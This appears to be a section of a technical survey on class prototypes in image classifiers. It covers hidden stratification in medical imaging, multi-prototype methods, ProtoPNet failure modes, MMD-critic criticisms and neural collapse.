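Many real classes contain subgroups that their labels do not record, which Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Their evidence comes from ordinary classifiers, not prototypes, but it shows which cases a summary of a class is likely to miss.

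A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a network that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, which is the usual treatment, while 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had one. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then found that the network ranked an image with pneumothorax above one without it 87% of the time overall, 94% when the pneumothorax case had a drain and 77% when it did not. An average over the class would mostly reflect treated lungs, even though the untreated cases are the dangerous ones.

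A rare form can also account for a large share of the errors. Another network detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures but 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. By these figures, subtle fractures were 6% of the cases and nearly a third of the misses.

Later studies look for such groups automatically. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) sorted 22,281 chest X-rays into 15 groups, using image features from a general-purpose model and the predictions of a classifier for enlarged hearts. The classifier's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups based on recorded details such as age, sex and the angle of the X-ray.

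The lowest figure is less informative than it looks because the sorting used the classifier's predictions. One group consisted almost entirely of images that the classifier had called positive. About 61% of them were positive, so an accuracy of 61% was nearly automatic. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), the study's forerunner, reports an even lower accuracy for the same reason, 5% on a group of 738 skin lesions. Only 17 of the lesions were malignant, and almost all of the group were false alarms.

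Two groups of side-view X-rays from the 2026 study are better evidence of a hidden form. Their recorded details were similar, but accuracy was 91% on one group and 85% on the other. Comparing the categories in the patients' records would not have revealed this difference.

### Several prototypes per class

The obvious remedy is to give each form its own prototype, as Zhang and colleagues also proposed for their digits. Le and colleagues describe in their survey a general shift toward several prototypes per class, because a single prototype becomes a bottleneck when a class varies a lot. *T-DuMpRa* (2026), a method for classifying medical images, uses k-means to build several prototypes per class to preserve differences between imaging devices and between disease subtypes, which a single average would smooth away.

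K-means finds large groups easily but can miss a small one, even if it is well separated. Suppose 49.5% of a class's codes are at 0, 49.5% are at 1 and 1% are at 3, and we ask for two prototypes. K-means is designed to minimise the average squared distance from each code to its nearest prototype. If the rare group gets its own prototype, the other 99% have to share one at 0.5, and the average is about 0.25. If the rare group shares a prototype with the codes at 1, the average is only about 0.04. The average is therefore lowest with prototypes at 0 and 1.04, which leaves the rare group almost 2 away from the nearest one. A third prototype would solve the problem, but in practice nobody knows the number of groups in advance.

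In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) found that standard clustering often missed small groups, which were frequently the ones their classifier handled badly. Their method, GEORGE, deliberately makes too many clusters, filters out the spurious ones, and then trains a new classifier to do well on the cluster where it performs worst. Across four image tasks, this cut the error rate on the worst true subgroup by 22% on average. The same training with the true subgroup labels cut it by 51%, so the clusters captured a useful part of the hidden structure but not all of it.

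Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also had mixed results with k-means. In the pneumothorax class, 17% of images showed a drain in the cluster where the classifier made many errors, compared with 84% in the cluster where it made few. On X-rays of bones and joints, k-means failed to separate the subgroups that a radiologist had labelled.

A more basic limit is that clustering a network's features may not reveal variation that is irrelevant to its labels, because training encourages the network to ignore that variation, as *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out. Sohoni and colleagues offer a partial answer. A classifier's scores depend only on its last-layer features, so if its accuracy differs between two subgroups, the distributions of those features must differ too.

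That trace may be faint, and a subgroup that the classifier handles well may leave none. This is acceptable if we only want to find errors, but if we want prototypes that show the variety of the class, it is safer to use features from a separate general-purpose model, like those in the studies by Bissoto and colleagues.

### Exaggeration in synthesised prototypes

A prototype made by averaging can fall between the members of a class, and one made by searching for the highest score tends to be extreme. The two-pixel classifier from the background section scores class A as pixel 1 minus pixel 2, so the highest score is 1, at (1, 0). If the images of class A are spread evenly over their half of the square, their average is (0.67, 0.33), which scores 0.33. Only 1% of them score above 0.9, so the synthesised prototype at (1, 0) is more extreme than almost every member.

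This happens because training rewards a classifier for telling classes apart, not specifically for scoring typical members highest. An image that lies further from the other classes often scores higher than a typical member. A smoothness penalty or random transformations can remove noise from the result, but they do not make the search stop at typical members. We would expect such a search to produce the unusually strong unit activations found in Dean and Sarkar's prototypes.

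A possible remedy is for the search to aim for the average score of real images instead of the maximum. The search would then no longer favor exaggerated images, but this does not identify a typical image. In the example, every image on the line segment from (0.33, 0) to (1, 0.67) has the average score. The search would also need to match other properties of real images, such as the network's internal response to them, and would then depend on having data.

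An exaggerated prototype can still help show what separates a class from competing classes. For example, the face in the "academic gown" prototype led to a correct prediction about mortarboards, but the prototype could not show how common such faces were among the photographs of gowns.

### Duplicates and background

Prototypes that a network learns during training can also fail by duplicating each other. Part of ProtoPNet's training pulls images towards the nearest prototype of their class. Once one prototype is close, that part of the training does nothing to make the others cover a different form.

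Santiago, Correia and colleagues (2023), in *Global and Local Explanations for Skin Cancer Diagnosis Using Prototypes*, noticed this lack of variety in ProtoPNet. They also found a problem with rare diagnoses: training keeps pushing their prototypes away from images of common ones, but seldom pulls them towards images of their own class. They therefore trained prototypes to follow the centres of clusters within each class. If $\bar f$ is the current centre and $f$ is the feature vector of the $n$-th image assigned to it, the update is

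$$\bar f \leftarrow \Big(1 - \frac{1}{n}\Big)\bar f + \frac{1}{n} f ,$$

which is a running average. For each of eight diagnoses, the network started with ten prototypes for whole images and ten for patches.

Many of these were still redundant. When one training image was the nearest neighbour of several prototypes, Santiago and colleagues kept only the closest prototype. This removed 35% of the prototypes on average. Average accuracy over the diagnoses fell by only 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points in the five networks that combined both types. This method may miss some duplicates, since two prototypes can have different nearest images that look almost the same. The number of prototypes is therefore a poor measure of how much of a class they cover.

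A prototype can also show something outside the object. In *Delving into the Explainability of Prototype-Based CNN for Biological Cell Analysis*, Blanchard, Delézay and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet to distinguish cells exposed to an inflammatory protein from unexposed cells. They wanted the prototypes to show how the protein changes a cell's internal structure, but one prototype showed empty background.

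Training may favour background because it is easy to find in every image. Training gave ten times as much weight to the reward for having a prototype near some patch of each image as to the penalty for being near patches of the other class. The fault was in what the network had learned, so a better method of drawing the highlights would not have fixed it.

Blanchard and colleagues used a second program to outline each cell and then changed the distance between a patch $z$ and a prototype $p$ to

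$$d = \|z - p\|_2 + a M_z ,$$

where $M_z$ marks patches outside the cell and $a$ is a large number. Background patches then count as very far from every prototype, so they can no longer produce a match. This requires knowing in advance that the background is irrelevant. In a class such as "ice bear", where the habitat may influence the classifier, a mask would change the classifier and remove the evidence of its habit.

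They also fixed the final weights at 1 for a prototype's own class and -0.5 for the other. Only a few prototypes had closely resembled the cells when the weights were trainable. More did after this change, and they showed a greater variety of structures. Accuracy rose to 89.8%, compared with 83.9% and 77.5% for the two earlier networks with masks.

### Showing the examples that fit worst

Even genuine, varied prototypes can mislead people into thinking that the whole class looks like them. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, propose also showing "criticisms", which are class members that the prototypes represent badly. Their method, MMD-critic, selects both prototypes and criticisms from real images, so it cannot produce a blend or a caricature.

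The method needs a kernel $k(x, y)$, a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. From the $n$ images of a class, it selects a set $S$ of $m$ prototypes that makes the following quantity, the squared maximum mean discrepancy, as small as possible:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{n} k(x_i,x_j) \;-\; \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in S} k(x_i,x_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j\in S} k(x_i,x_j).$$

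The first term does not depend on the choice of prototypes. The second lowers the total when prototypes resemble many images, and the third raises it when prototypes resemble one another. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) used MMD-critic to find class prototypes and describes the search, which starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the image that lowers the total most.

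To find criticisms, the method compares how common images like $x$ are in the class and among the prototypes:

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x,x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j\in S} k(x,x_j).$$

The prototypes under-represent images like $x$ when $w(x)$ is positive and over-represent them when it is negative. MMD-critic selects images for which $w(x)$ is far from zero. An extra term, $\log\det K_C$, keeps the selected criticisms varied, where $K_C$ contains the similarities between them.

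For example, suppose 45% of sevens are plain, 45% have a crossbar and 10% have a hook. Let the similarity be 1 between two sevens of the same form and 0 between sevens of different forms. With two prototypes, the method selects a plain seven and a crossed one. Then $w$ is -0.05 for both of these forms and 0.10 for hooked sevens, so a hooked seven is the first criticism. Without criticisms, a hooked seven would not appear until the fifth prototype, because a smaller set that included one would over-represent hooked sevens.

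In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), the criticisms for aeroplanes in CIFAR-10 have white backgrounds or unusual shapes, which suggests that most aeroplanes in the data are passenger jets in the sky. The criticisms Kim and colleagues found for dog breeds in ImageNet included dogs in costumes and a black and white photograph.

Four people took part in a test of the method. Each question showed six related groups of animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and asked which group a new image belonged to, so guessing would be right 17% of the time. Three of the four conditions used the same number of images, so criticisms replaced some prototypes.

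| Images shown | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Random selection | 55% | 1.31 |
| All images | 56% | 1.86 |

The participants did much better with selected examples than with random ones, and seeing all the images did not help. The evidence for criticisms in particular is weak. Each participant answered 18 questions that counted, an average of 18 answers per condition, so the 12.5-point advantage amounts to about two answers. Kim and colleagues call it a pilot study. It also tested how well people understood groups of images, not how a classifier behaved.

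The selection also depends heavily on the kernel. If similarity means pixel distance, an ordinary 7 written further to the left could become a criticism. The mathematical guarantee for the search is also of little practical help. In *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, a talk about the method, Jitkrittum (2017) gives conditions under which the step-by-step search reaches at least 63% of the best possible result. For 100 images, they require any two different images to be at most about a millionth as similar as an image is to itself. With so little similarity, all sets of the same size would score almost equally well, and no image would be meaningfully more typical than another.

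Criticisms could also be useful in verification. If a criticism lies outside the region of radius $r$ around a prototype, the region excludes at least one known member of the class, and a person can judge from the image whether the omission matters.

### When one mean per class is enough

There is a serious case for single prototypes, at least inside a network. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of network on seven sets of images, from MNIST to ImageNet. They continued training long after the networks had learned to classify nearly all the training images correctly. They observed four tendencies, which they call neural collapse:

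- The last-layer features of each class gather at their mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and equally far apart. With ten classes, the angle between any two approaches 96 degrees.
- The final weights for each class line up with its mean.
- The network's answer approaches the class with the nearest mean.

If $h$ is the feature vector of an image, $\mu_c$ is the mean of class $c$, and $w_c$ and $b_c$ are the final weights and constant for that class, the last tendency is

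$$\arg\max_c\,(w_c \cdot h + b_c) \;\longrightarrow\; \arg\min_c \|h - \mu_c\|_2 .$$

An ordinary network thus becomes a nearest-prototype classifier with one prototype per class. If the collapse is complete, the class mean contains everything about the training images that the last layer could use. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) lists proofs that collapse is the best solution for common training objectives, including results for ResNets and transformers. Many of these proofs assume that training can set the features freely, regardless of the images.

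In practice, the extent of the collapse depends on the task. In *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measure the ratio of the spread of each class's features to the length of its mean vector. The ratio averages 0.00075 on MNIST but 0.33 on ImageNet. They attribute the difference to ImageNet's difficulty and to common training practices. Training usually stops before a full collapse, and random changes to the training images add variety within each class.

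The spread also differs between classes. Classes with low accuracy tend to have more varied features, and one standard ImageNet network's accuracy ranges from 16% on its worst class to 100% on its best. A mean therefore tends to be least representative for the classes where the network makes the most mistakes, which are the ones an investigator most wants to understand. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) also notes that standard training does not enforce collapse.

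Prototypes can also misrepresent new images. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that collapse often occurs on training images but not on test images. They explain that a full collapse of new images onto the correct means is unrealistic, because if it happened for training sets of every size, even a network trained on ten images would classify new ones as well as possible. They also found that with more training data, test images gathered more tightly around their means, but training images gathered less tightly.

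Even where the features do collapse, small differences can preserve the subgroups. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs, and trained a network on the five merged labels. Its features formed five tight groups, as neural collapse predicts, but each group contained two smaller clusters, one for each original class. The researchers used these clusters to reconstruct the ten labels, then trained a simple classifier on the reconstructed labels. It labelled 93% of test images correctly, about as many as the same type of network trained on the original labels.

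The merged class shows why an image close to the mean in feature space may not be typical. An aeroplane and a dog can both have features very close to the mean, but neither shows what the class looks like. If the collapse were complete, every training image would be at the mean, so distance from it could not single out any of them. The mean would accurately describe how the network treats the class, but it would not show what kinds of images the class contains.

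### What a typical member leaves out

Psychologists have a similar debate about how people represent categories. According to prototype theories, people compare a new object with a summary of the category's usual features, while according to exemplar theories, they compare it with individual members they remember. A summary of birds might include small size, flight and song. Memories of individual birds also preserve exceptions and combinations of features. For example, many small birds sing and most large ones do not.

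The two-pixel classes have the same grey average, so comparing images with the averages cannot separate them, but comparing images with the four class members separates them perfectly. In a presentation of MMD-critic, Kim and colleagues cite research on fire-fighters and others who reason from examples when making complex decisions. They add that people tend to over-generalise from examples, which is why they show criticisms as well as prototypes.

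Storing more examples does not automatically make a better classifier, however, as Voráček and Hein's results on MNIST showed.
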